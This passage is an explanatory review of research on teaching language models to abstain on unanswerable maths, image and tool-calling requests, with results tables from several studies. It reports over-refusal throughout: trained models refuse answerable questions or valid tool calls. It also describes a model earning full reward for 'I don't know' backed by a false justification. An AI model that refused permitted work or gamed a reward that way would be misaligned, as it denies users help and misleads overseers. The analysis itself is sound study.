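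A model that has been told a task is impossible only has to word the refusal, whereas Alpaca's teacher had to recognize the problem first. However, NVIDIA reported no separate test of this data, so it is unclear whether the recipe worked. Zhang and colleagues' results with Alpaca give some reason for doubt, since their 7B student barely changed when they added refusals without removing the invented answers.

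Most of the later experiments use mathematics, where a small edit can make a sound problem unanswerable.

### Breaking a problem on purpose

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, built a dataset called Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). They started from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 competition problems with answers, and had OpenAI's o3-mini alter the problems. The prompt told it to avoid words such as "unspecified" that would give the change away, to try solving the new version, and to alter it again if it succeeded. It could also decline to change a problem. The prompt described five alterations, with these examples:

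| Alteration | Original | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Delete key information | Suzanne runs a 5-kilometer race for charity | Suzanne runs a race for charity |
| Make key information ambiguous | Nadine has 20 white pebbles | Nadine has more than 20 white pebbles |
| Add an unrealistic condition | A machine makes 30 cans every 30 minutes | It makes 30 cans every 0 minutes |
| Ask about an unrelated object | How many marbles does Alex have? | How many does Johnson have? (the problem mentions no Johnson) |
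| Delete the question | How old is Jennifer's sister now? | How? |

In one SUM problem, someone erases a number from a set of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The altered version omits the original problem's condition that the set begins with 1.

Suppose there were *n* numbers at first. The remaining n − 1 numbers add up to (602/17)(n − 1), which is a whole number only if n − 1 is a multiple of 17. Trying the multiples in turn gives four sets that fit:

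| Numbers on the board | First and last | Erased number |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27 to 44 | 37 |
| 35 | 18 to 52 | 21 |
| 52 | 10 to 61 | 40 |
| 69 | 1 to 69 | 7 |

Only the last set begins with 1, so the original answer is 7. Without that condition, nothing in the problem favors one set over another.

A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The same model trained with SUM correctly replied "I don't know", but justified this with the false claim that infinitely many combinations fit. The training reward checks only the final answer, so this reply would receive full marks.

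### Reinforcement learning with and without SUM

Shi and colleagues trained four models on DeepScaleR for 200 steps each, replacing 0, 1, 10, 30 or 50% of the problems with unanswerable versions. Every question ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. A response scored 1 if it correctly answered a sound problem or said "I don't know" to a SUM problem, and 0 otherwise.

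Without SUM, answering "I don't know" never receives a reward, so guessing is never worse. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP, a set of human-labeled word problems. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it refused 8%. Shi and colleagues call this drop the hallucination tax.

The next table compares training without SUM to training with 10% SUM. SelfAware consists of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located.

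| Model | SUM test refused | UMWP refused | SelfAware refused | GSM8K accuracy | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 72% → 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 43% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 70% → 70% |

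The small mathematics model needed a larger share of SUM problems. It learned to refuse about 90% of unanswerable questions when SUM made up 30% of the training problems. When the share rose to 50%, average accuracy on the answerable tests fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 50 and 53% throughout.

At 10%, these gains are much larger than the 7B student's gain from added refusals in the Alpaca experiment. One likely reason is that invented answers to SUM problems never earn a reward, whereas the Alpaca students were still trained on answers the teacher had invented.

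The SelfAware result doesn't establish that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge in general, although Shi and colleagues take it as evidence of this. SelfAware contained only unanswerable questions, and all five tests with answerable questions were about mathematics or physics. A model that refused every factual question, even one about the capital of France, would score 100% on SelfAware and lose no points on the other tests.

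The reward itself gives a reason to worry about over-refusal. Let *s* be the probability, as far as the model can tell, that a problem is sound, and *p* its chance of solving the problem if it is. Answering earns *sp* on average and refusing earns 1 − *s*, so refusing is better whenever

s < 1/(1 + p).

For an easy problem with p = 0.9, the model should refuse only if it is at least 47% sure that something is wrong. For a hard problem with p = 0.05, being 5% sure is enough.

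The scores don't clearly confirm the resulting prediction that over-refusal is worst on hard problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost five points on GSM8K, the easiest test, and none on MATH-500. GSM8K's word problems about shops and cookies may leave everyday assumptions unstated, which a model trained to look for gaps could mistake for missing conditions. The same model also fell from 57% to 50% on AMC 2023, a competition test, but that test has only 40 problems. The small mathematics model lost ten points there even though it hardly learned to refuse. Shi and colleagues report only accuracy, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from refusals.

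The hallucination tax also varies widely between experiments. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured abstention on AbstentionBench before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Without special instructions to abstain, the F1 score fell by 1.2 to 2.6 points for three Qwen3 models, but by 14.9 points for a three-billion-parameter Llama model.

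Refusal results also depend heavily on whether the prompt invites a refusal. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on answerable problems alone. With Shi and colleagues' instruction inviting refusal in the prompt, the model still scored 74% for refusing UMWP problems. Its earlier supervised training had included problems with missing conditions, which may explain why it still refused. On a separate measure of how it handled the same kind of problem, it scored 8.8 out of 100, where refusing everything would score 50. The gap between the two scores suggests that a model's refusal rate when explicitly invited to refuse is a poor predictor of what it does when a user forgets a number.

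### Faulty labels and overconfident teachers

Models asked to make problems unanswerable sometimes alter them incorrectly. SUM reports that two of its authors checked 300 random samples from o3-mini and GPT-4o and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's alterations correct, against 66.78% of GPT-4o's. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.519, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. At o3-mini's rate, a training set with 4,000 SUM problems would contain over 500 incorrectly altered ones. Some of these would still be solvable, and the reward would teach the model to refuse them.

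Even among the published examples, one label is debatable. The problem states that the two hands of a clock make an angle at 2:15 and then asks for "the previous angle". It is labelled "unanswerable" because it mentions no earlier angle, but a reader could reasonably take "the previous angle" to mean the one just mentioned, which is 22.5°.

*FaultyMath*, a test set of 363 faulty problems, went through more checking. Rahman, Ye and colleagues (2024) describe it in *From Blind Solvers to Logical Thinkers*. They asked GPT-4 to make 2,000 problems from MATH unsolvable and explain what was wrong with each. GPT-4 then tried to solve each new problem, read the explanation, and judged whether the problem was faulty. Rahman and colleagues kept only the 635 problems that GPT-4 judged faulty but had failed to recognize as faulty when solving them. Two people confirmed that 363 of these were faulty and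 found the other 272 solvable.

Dividing 363 by the original 2,000 does not give a success rate, because the filter also removed problems whose faults GPT-4 had easily spotted. It is more telling that 43% of the problems that passed GPT-4's own check were sound. The selection rule probably contributed to this, since a problem that GPT-4 solves without noticing anything odd may have a subtle fault or none at all.

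Tong and colleagues had better results with a language model that checks both the solution to the original problem and whether the altered version can still be solved. Experts labeled 556 candidate problems and confirmed 94.4% of those the model accepted as unanswerable.

The answers need checking too. SUM has labels but no reasoning, so Li and colleagues had a teacher, Qwen3-235B, write full replies to its problems. They kept only replies that ended in one of two set verdicts, either that the model did not know or that the problem contained a contradiction. This filter removes replies in which the teacher claimed to solve an impossible problem, along with some wrongly labeled problems that the teacher solved correctly.

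About 23,000 replies remained. Li and colleagues combined them with 57,000 answerable mathematics examples, fine-tuned student models on the mixture, and then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics. They compared these students with others that had first learned to judge which of two solutions to a problem was more trustworthy, and had seen no SUM data. The SUM students had higher F1 scores for abstention, but they refused many more questions that had answers:

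| Student | Prompt | Accuracy on answerable questions, compared with the other method |
|---|---|---|
| 14B | Invites abstention | 68.1% against 84.0% |
| 14B | Ordinary | 76.7% against 85.2% |
| 4B | Invites abstention | 16.0 points lower |
| 4B | Ordinary | 10.8 points lower |

This over-refusal barely shows in the mathematics scores. The 14B SUM student averaged 67.2% on mathematics tests, the same as a student trained with ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The 4B SUM student averaged 52.9%, against 54.2% for its ordinarily trained counterpart. The over-refusal appeared on AbstentionBench's answerable questions, which cover many subjects. Shi and colleagues tested accuracy on mathematics and physics, so they could easily have missed it. But SUM made up 29% of Li and colleagues' fine-tuning data, and a smaller share might have caused less over-refusal.

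### More useful answers than "I don't know"

In the original version of Suzanne's problem, her parents pledge $10 for the first kilometer and double the amount for each one after that. For 5 kilometers they owe 10 + 20 + 40 + 80 + 160 = $310. When the length of the race is missing, a model can reply honestly in several ways:

- Refuse: "I don't know."
- Name the gap: "The problem doesn't give the length of the race."
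- Answer conditionally: "For a race of *n* kilometers, they owe 10(2ⁿ − 1) dollars."
- Ask: "How long is the race?"

All four are true, but a bare refusal leaves Suzanne unsure whether she forgot something or the model can't do the sum. The conditional answer is nearly a complete solution.

Tong and colleagues designed a reward that distinguishes between such replies. A language model made the training problems by setting out each solution as a graph of conditions and intermediate results, altering a condition on the path to the answer, and rewriting the problem around the change. One original problem defines [n] as the sum of the factors of n, for every positive integer n, and asks for 11. Since [11] = 12, the answer is [12] = 28. The altered version defines [n] only for numbers below 10, so [11] is undefined.

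Another model then sorted each of the student's replies into one of five categories:

| Reply | Reward in training | Score on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing information | 1.0 | 100 |
| Gives a conditional answer | 0.6 | 75 |
| Abstains | 0.3 | 50 |
| States an assumption and answers | −0.3 | 25 |
| Invents something without saying so | −1.0 | 0 |

The ranking of responses is partly subjective. "Assuming that the definition also covers larger numbers, the answer is 28" receives a penalty, even though it states its assumption and may be what the user wanted. A response that points out the missing information has no category of its own and would presumably count as abstaining.

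In Tong and colleagues' experiments, about 30% of the training problems had missing conditions. They compared the graded reward with one given only for "I don't know" on the same problems, and with training on answerable problems alone. People verified the 274 problems in their benchmark. AIME is a hard mathematics competition for high-school students.

| Model | Reward | Missing-condition benchmark | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
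|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Correct answers only | 8.7 | 93.9% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Graded | 51.7 | 91.5% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Correct answers only | 5.3 | 94.8% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | "I don't know" | 49.4 | 89.7% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Graded | 57.2 | 90.6% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct answers only | 6.2 | 84.2% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | "I don't know" | 51.3 | 83.3% | 4.3% |
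| Llama 3.1 8B | Graded | 53.6 | 81.4% | 4.2% |

Both rewards taught the models to avoid inventing conditions most of the time. The extra benefit of the graded reward is less clear. A model that refused every problem would score 50, so Qwen3-8B's average of 51.7 could mean that it mostly refused, or that it asked some good questions but still invented some conditions. The three-point difference on 274 problems could also be due to chance. The eight-point gain for Qwen3-14B is more convincing. But Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark favors the model trained with the graded reward, because it scores answers on the same scale as that reward.

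They also report that abstention appeared early in training and that conditional answers and questions partly replaced it later. This suggests that abstaining is easier to learn than either of those responses.

As in Shi and colleagues' results, over-refusal lowered scores more on GSM8K than on harder tests. The plain "I don't know" reward lowered Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score by 5.8 points, and the graded reward lowered it by 2.4. Having to say what is missing may make a model less likely to treat a complete problem as incomplete, though Llama's score fell more with the graded reward. The graded reward did not lower Qwen3-8B's score on LiveBench, a broad test of ordinary tasks.

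The share of problems with missing conditions made a bigger difference than the kind of reward. In shorter training runs with the graded reward, Tong and colleagues found:

| Share with missing conditions | Missing-condition benchmark | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1% | 60.8% |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1% | 52.6% |

### Asking and then using the reply

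In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models in conversations of at most four turns, half of them about complete problems and half about problems with one sentence deleted. If the model reported insufficient information, the training program supplied the missing sentence, and the model could then solve the problem. If it tried to answer too early, it received negative feedback.

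Detecting the missing information accounted for 30% of the reward, and this share was halved for each turn the model had wasted. Solving the completed problem accounted for the other 70%. Asking about a problem that was already complete brought a penalty, so the model had no reason to ask every time, which would be an easy way to score well if every problem were incomplete.

The delay matters because untrained models often notice that information is missing and carry on. Qiu and colleagues found that these models wrote phrases like "we need to know", soon followed by "let us assume". On one set of altered word problems, 63% of their text came after the first sign of doubt, and training reduced this to 27%.

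These are the results on GSM8K problems with a sentence missing, for two small models:

| Model and method | Gap detected | Problem solved in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, told that information may be missing | 45.7% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, supervised fine-tuning | 64.6% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reinforcement learning | 90.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 28.0% | 20.6% |
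| Qwen2.5-3B, told that information may be missing | 81.5% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, supervised fine-tuning | 90.3% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning | 88.0% | 73.5% |

The larger model's success at detection came mostly from a sentence in the prompt, and fine-tuning did slightly better at detection than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning still led to 11 points more solved problems, so its advantage there came from better use of the sentence missing from the problem once the model received it.

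Over-refusal was low. The precision and recall that Qiu and colleagues report on an even mix of complete and incomplete problems imply that the trained 1.5B model wrongly stopped on about 3.5% of the complete ones and the 3B model on about 1.7%. Before training, the rates were 2.2% and 2.5%. Accuracy on ordinary GSM8K rose from 52.0% to 69.7% for the 1.5B model and from 77.1% to 83.7% for the 3B model. Qiu and colleagues suggest that learning to check for gaps makes a model reason more carefully. A simpler explanation is that half of the training consisted of practice on complete mathematics problems. Training a comparison model only on those problems would have shown which explanation is right.

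To count as asking, the model only had to write "insufficient information" in its answer field, and the program then supplied exactly the right sentence. Real users may need to be told which detail is missing, and Qiu and colleagues say that they did not directly measure the quality of the clarification. They did test evasive replies such as "Don't ask me", after which the model should stop. The 1.5B model's success rate in that test rose from 62.5% to 86.7%.

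### Refusing problems that are too hard

A model can also learn to say "I don't know" without seeing any unanswerable problems. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) used only mathematics problems with known answers. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" a value *c* in between. A model should then try a problem if its probability of solving it is above *c* and abstain if it is below.

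Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to find this policy. With c = 0.4, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters ended up abstaining on every training problem, much like the search agent with a bonus for refusing. In a maze game where the player could head for a safe square instead of the exit, the player stopped using the safe square when its reward was 0.1 and stopped looking for the exit when the reward was 0.3 or more.

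The cause is that a model learns little from outcomes it almost never produces. Suppose it solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts and otherwise abstains. Doubling its success rate adds only 0.0006 to the expected reward when c = 0.4, so there is hardly any pressure to try. Arora and colleagues therefore maximized a different quantity:

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error)).

Here the same doubling adds 0.6 × log 2, or about 0.42, no matter how rare success is. With this objective, the 1.7B model solved 21% of the training problems and abstained on 58%.

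The new objective also changes the best policy. If every attempt at a problem succeeds with a fixed probability *p* below *c*, the objective is highest when the model attempts the problem a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time. With c = 0.8 and p = 0.1, that is about 22%, whereas the original reward would favor never trying. The new objective therefore makes the model guess a little more often than the stated reward implies, but it keeps training from collapsing.

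Arora and colleagues trained a single model on five values of *c*, each with its own sentence in the prompt, from "always attempt an answer" to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing". On AIME problems, the most cautious setting reduced the 4B model's errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and its correct answers by 3.1 percentage points. The model abstained on roughly three-quarters of the problems, most of which it would otherwise have got wrong.

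The caution also carried over to AbstentionBench, where the F1 score rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. This suggests that unanswerable training problems aren't necessary, although the test prompts contained the same cues and "I don't know" option as the training prompts.

That reply does not show why the model gave it. One AIME problem is about an urn with red and blue marbles. The trained model made an algebra mistake and found that the product of two whole numbers had to be 5/3, which is impossible. It wrote that the problem might have no solution, then that it had probably made a mistake, and answered "I don't know". The SUM reward would also count that answer as correct for an urn problem that really did contradict itself.

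## Experiments with missing images and missing tools

Deciding whether an altered mathematics problem still has an answer takes work, and o3-mini got the alteration wrong in about 13% of the SUM problems that people checked. The check can be simpler for images and tools, because a program can detect whether a photograph is attached or a tool is on the list. Early work on visual training data made little use of this kind of check, because the teacher model never received the photographs.

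### Teachers that read only captions

In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained LLaVA, an early vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. They used GPT-4 to write the training examples, but it accepted only text, so they gave it several human-written captions for each photograph, a list of objects, and the coordinates of a box around each object. From these, GPT-4 wrote 158,000 examples as if it were looking at the photographs. They then trained LLaVA on the examples together with the photographs.

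In one example, the captions describe people loading luggage into a black vehicle in an underground garage. GPT-4 wrote a question about what challenge the people face and answered that they have to fit everything in, which appears almost word for word in one caption. If it had written a question about the color of a suitcase or the driver's age, it would have had to guess the answer. The photograph would probably show the color but not the age. Liu and colleagues wanted only questions with definite answers, but GPT-4 had only the captions to judge which questions the photograph could answer. Captions also include their writers' guesses. One caption describes the car as being packed for a trip, though unpacking after a trip might look much the same.

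Cha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation*, prompted the teacher to write questions and answers using only information in the caption, and to avoid questions that the caption leaves open. The resulting dataset, CAP2QA, has about 874,000 pairs and is based on the same photo collection as LLaVA's data. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on each dataset and asked both copies what objects were in a set of test images. The copy trained on LLaVA's data mentioned at least one object that wasn't there in 76% of its answers, compared with 9% for the copy trained on CAP2QA.

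Answer length explains part of this gap. Answers average 61 words in LLaVA's data and five in CAP2QA's, so the student trained on LLaVA's data probably wrote more and had more chances to make mistakes. But it also named fewer of the objects that were in the images (21%, against 32% for the other student), which length can't explain.

A different remedy is to show the teacher model the image. *To See is to Believe* (2023) used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and told it to ask only questions it could answer confidently from the image. These could include questions about things clearly absent from the image, with a negative answer.

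### Adding questions that the photograph cannot answer

Training on CAP2QA made models invent less but did not teach them to abstain. In a follow-up paper, *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation: Know What You Don't Know* (2024), Cha, Lee and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on questions that at least one person had been unable or unwilling to answer. The model expressed doubt on 3.7% of them, and on only 0.4% after CAP2QA was added to its training data. This agrees with Becker and colleagues' results for text.

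The follow-up therefore added unanswerable questions on purpose. They came from VQAv2, a collection of human-written questions about photographs with about ten human answers each. Cha and colleagues selected every question with at least one answer containing a phrase such as "unknown", "not sure" or "none", which gave 13,807 questions for training and 6,624 for testing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then wrote two replies to each question from the human answers, again without the image. The replies in the training part of this dataset, IDK-Instructions, are more varied than the stock phrases that Zhang and colleagues used. For example, the reply to a question about what utensil is holding a vegetable is that no utensil is holding it and it is just lying on the plate.

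The selection rule was loose, since one doubtful person was enough for a question to be selected. One example in the prompt asks whether a bird is female. Six of ten people had said yes, but the model reply begins with "I don't know". "None", the most common of the phrases, can also be the right answer to a valid question, such as what toppings are on a plain pizza.

The table shows the effect on two students of adding the datasets one after another. OK-VQA is a test whose questions need outside knowledge.

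| Student | Training data | Doubt expressed on the unanswerable test | VQAv2 accuracy | OK-VQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | LLaVA's data | 0.5% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| InstructBLIP | CAP2QA added | 0.5% | 59.1% | 44.8% |
| InstructBLIP | IDK-Instructions added | 62.9% | 64.2% | 56.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Its own data | 3.7% | 75.0% | 68.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CAP2QA added | 0.4% | 73.6% | 62.4% |
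| LLaVA-1.5 | IDK-Instructions added | 83.7% | 69.5% | 73.6% |

The gains in ordinary accuracy call for some caution because a reply counted as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in it. Some training replies express doubt and then list several possible answers, so a student model that copies this style can get credit for both abstaining and answering in the same reply.

Cha and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the students expressed doubt about answerable questions. Another of their tests, POPE, gives a hint. It asks whether a named object is in a picture, and the answer is yes for half of the questions. On the version with randomly chosen absent objects, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy and share of yes answers imply that before training on IDK-Instructions it failed to confirm about 11% of the objects that were present, and afterwards 27%. Its false yes answers fell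 from about 12% to 3%, so it had become more reluctant to say yes whether or not the object was there.

### Blank images and wrong images

Ahmed and colleagues, whose proof about inputs missing from the training data came up earlier, made questions unanswerable by changing only the picture. They took 3,000 questions from ten subject areas, including chest X-rays and scanned documents, and showed each one with four different images:

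- the correct image
- a black image
- a wrong image from the same area, such as another patient's X-ray
- a wrong image from a different area

With the correct image, the training answer did not change. With the black image, it became "I can't answer this question from this image because it is blank." With the wrong images, it became a similar sentence, but the reason given was that the picture did not show what the question was about.

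Training had two stages. The first used no answers. It gave the model a question with five candidate images and adjusted the projector, the part that passes image features to the language model, so that the question matched the correct image best. If s₀ is the similarity between the question and the correct image, and s₁ to s₄ are the similarities for the other four, the loss is

−log [exp(s₀/0.2) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/0.2)],

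where the sum covers all five. The loss is small when the correct image is well ahead of the rest. The second stage froze the projector and fine-tuned the language model on all 12,000 pairs of question and image, giving equal weight to the four kinds of image.

Ahmed and colleagues call a reply a "mirage", a term from an earlier test of public models, if it treats a blank or wrong image as if it supported the question. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 new questions, averaged over four training runs:

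| Image shown | Error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, different area | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same area | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | Abstention | 2.6% | 14.8% |

A model can recognize a black image without reading the question, but it has to compare the image with the question to notice that an X-ray is the wrong one. Training helped much less with wrong X-rays, and the order was the same in all 15 training runs, which covered ten base models. Across those runs, the overall mirage rate fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The true rates are probably somewhat lower, because the language model that judged the replies counted more mirages than human labelers did.

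The rate of false abstention varied unpredictably, from 3.5% to 25.0% over the four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with identical settings. In one run of InternVL3-8B it reached 44.3%, and accuracy on correct images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. The runs with the fewest mirages had the most false abstentions.

Much of this variation seems to be in how readily a model refuses, and less of it in how well the model tells right images from wrong ones. When Ahmed and colleagues lowered the probability of the token that starts a refusal in one trained model, false abstention dropped from 29.2% to 10.0%, while mirages rose from 6.0% to 10.3%. A developer can therefore adjust the balance between the two errors after training, which takes much less compute than training again.

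Instructing the untrained model to abstain when necessary also reduced mirages, to 7.0%, but the model then refused 38.0% of the questions with correct images.

### Which training examples made the difference

Ahmed and colleagues then repeated the second stage with different subsets of the examples. The middle columns give mirage rates on a separate set of 500 questions:

| Training examples | Black image | Wrong, same area | Wrong, different area | Correct image refused |
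|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Correct images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Correct and black images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Correct and both kinds of wrong image | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions and refusals | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

The second row matters most for filtering because every example in that training set had the right image and the right answer, as it would after a perfect filter. The overall mirage rate still rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. In theory, such data do not determine how a model responds to a black image, but in practice the model learned to answer in that case too.

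Part of the reason may be that the training answers were short, mostly only a few tokens long. When Ahmed and colleagues told the untrained model to answer directly, its mirage rate doubled to 89.9%. Training on short answers could have the same effect, because they leave no room to say that the picture is black. Longer answers might do less damage, and another training run could have tested this.

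The last row resembles Zhang and colleagues' attempt to add refusals to Alpaca. The refusals in that row's training data were for questions that the text itself made unanswerable, and training on them carried over only weakly to missing images. Training on a public dataset of answers rejecting false premises about real pictures was similarly weak, with an overall mirage rate of 73.9%. Abstention did carry over to new subjects. When Ahmed and colleagues left one subject out of the second stage and tested on it, the average mirage rate was 9.0%, close to the 8.5% after training on all ten. A student model thus seems to need examples of each kind of fault more than examples from each subject.

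Random wrong images worked about as well as carefully chosen ones, and a single refusal sentence worked as well as two. The first training stage seems unnecessary for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. By itself it raised the mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%, and running it before the second stage added no clear benefit.

### Four ways to respond when a tool is missing

A language model with tools receives a list of them, each with a description and the parameters it needs. Suppose a weather tool requires a city and a date. *When2Call* distinguishes four responses to a request:

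- Call the tool, if it fits and the user has given both details.
- Ask a follow-up question, if the user has left out the city.
- Say that it is unable to help, if the request is for something else, such as train times.
- Answer directly, without a tool.

Every question in the dataset needs live information, a database or some other specialized tool, so a direct answer counts as a confabulation.

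To build the dataset, researchers at Harvard and NVIDIA took existing tool-calling questions and had Mixtral 8x22B, an open language model, write two new versions of each. For the first, a program picked one required parameter and Mixtral rewrote the question without it. They did this only for tools with at least two required parameters, because a question with no specifics left would be too easy to spot. For the second, Mixtral read the tool's description and wrote a related question that the tool could not answer. For example, a model with access to student records might receive a question about grades. These related questions are harder than unrelated ones, such as a question about the weather sent to a customer-service bot.

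The researchers then trained models with four and eight billion parameters in three ways. The baseline used supervised fine-tuning on ordinary tool-calling data. The second added the new examples to that data. The third started from the baseline and used preference training on pairs of correct and wrong responses. At test time, the choice was whichever of four ready-made responses the model found most probable, after an adjustment for length. The larger model chose correctly as follows:

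| Training | Tool call was right (1,295) | Follow-up question was right (1,062) | "Unable to answer" was right (1,295) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,261 | 288 | 218 |
| Supervised, with new examples | 1,143 | 752 | 520 |
| Preference | 992 | 681 | 850 |

The baseline model called the tool for 738 of the 1,062 requests with a missing parameter, which means it would have had to invent the value. Supervised training and preference training each reduced this to under 290. Preference training was much better at teaching the model to say that it couldn't help, but the resulting model made 269 fewer correct tool calls than the baseline. In 138 cases, it said it couldn't help when it had the right tool and all the details. The supervised model did this only 9 times, and its more common mistake was to ask a needless question (132 times).

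The paper nonetheless recommends preference training as the better balance. On a separate test in which the models had to write the tool calls themselves, the 8B model scored 62.2% at baseline, 57.5% after supervised training with the new examples and 62.5% after preference training. The results of the two tests may differ because one compares fixed wordings, and a student trained on similar refusals could assign a higher probability to the ready-made refusal without writing refusals more often. The preference data were also larger (10,500 examples against 6,000) and included pairs of correct and corrupted tool calls, so the training method was not the only difference.

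### Calling a tool that does not fit

In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) compared three sets of model-written tool-calling data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,793 examples of their own and on samples of the same size from two public datasets, ToolACE and APIGen. Their own data included small talk that needs no tool and requests missing a required detail, such as "Book a flight leaving Paris tomorrow". They also listed tools that resembled the right one but could not do the job.

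One part of BFCL, a public test of tool calling, has 240 requests for which the model should call no tool. The student trained on Greenstein and colleagues' data called an irrelevant tool on 17 of them, the ToolACE student on 11 and the APIGen student on 6. For example, the first student called a tool for searching lawsuits when asked about traffic laws in Texas. The same model without fine-tuning got 1.3% of these requests right, so training on any of the three datasets made it much better at not calling irrelevant tools. But the baseline depends on the set-up, since *When2Call* reports 40% for the same model on a newer version of the test.

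The differences between the three students are harder to interpret. The gap between 17 and 11 could easily be chance. The APIGen student, which made the fewest irrelevant calls, also did worst on simple requests that needed one call, with 61.5% correct against 82.0% for the student that made 17 errors. It may have been less likely to call any tool, relevant or not, and it had trained with a lower learning rate. It is also unclear which examples trained it to avoid irrelevant calls. *When2Call* lists APIGen among the datasets without unsuitable tools, whereas Greenstein and colleagues took examples that need no call from APIGen.

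High scores on this test do not guarantee that a model will avoid unnecessary tool calls on other data. The three student models were right only 29 to 69% of the time on requests from one another's datasets that required no tool call.

### Which labels a program can check

In most of these experiments, the label comes from how researchers made the example. If a program replaces a photograph with a black image, the photograph is known to be missing. A tool's specification lists its required parameters, so a program can choose exactly which detail to remove. *When2Call* reports no faults in an inspection of 50 of its questions with a missing parameter. Open text has no such list, so somebody has to decide whether a story or a mathematics problem lacks anything important.

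The advantage shrinks when the input is present but unsuitable. Of 50 *When2Call* questions that the tool was not supposed to answer, 9 had faults, and 4 of those were accidentally missing-input tasks because they mentioned something unspecified as if the model already had information about it. (The paper gives an 82% quality rate for all 100 questions, but this seems to describe only these 50, since 9 faults in 100 would leave 91%.) Ahmed and colleagues found something similar with images. Two people who labeled model replies disagreed on 13 of 140 cases with a black image, but on 46 of 140 with a wrong image from the same area.

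Developers could use the same method for the typical fault in Alpaca. They could take requests to summarize an article, delete the article from half of them, and write replies that ask for it. A program could check these labels as easily as it checks for a black image, and the student would learn from the intact half when to summarize.

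## Tests of finished models on unanswerable requests

The models people use have been through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and usually reinforcement learning, mostly on data their developers keep private. Outside researchers can't change that data, but they can send unanswerable requests to the finished models and count how often these models make something up.

### Before and after reasoning training

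In one of the broadest tests, Kirichenko and colleagues ran 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on AbstentionBench, which contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions along with answerable ones. They mainly measured the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

The results depended heavily on the dataset. Some models were nearly perfect on questions about unknowable facts, but scores fell close to zero on multiple-choice medical questions that lacked the patient's details. Model size made almost no difference. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions, the 70-billion version on 64% and the 405-billion version on 68%.

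Training for reasoning, which teaches a model to write out long working before it answers, made a large difference. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from:

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| The same model after reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
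| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| The same model after reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

Abstention fell by 24 percentage points on average, and it also fell in mathematics and science, where reasoning models are supposed to be strongest. Some of the mathematics questions were cut to their final sentence, and the models often invented the missing facts.

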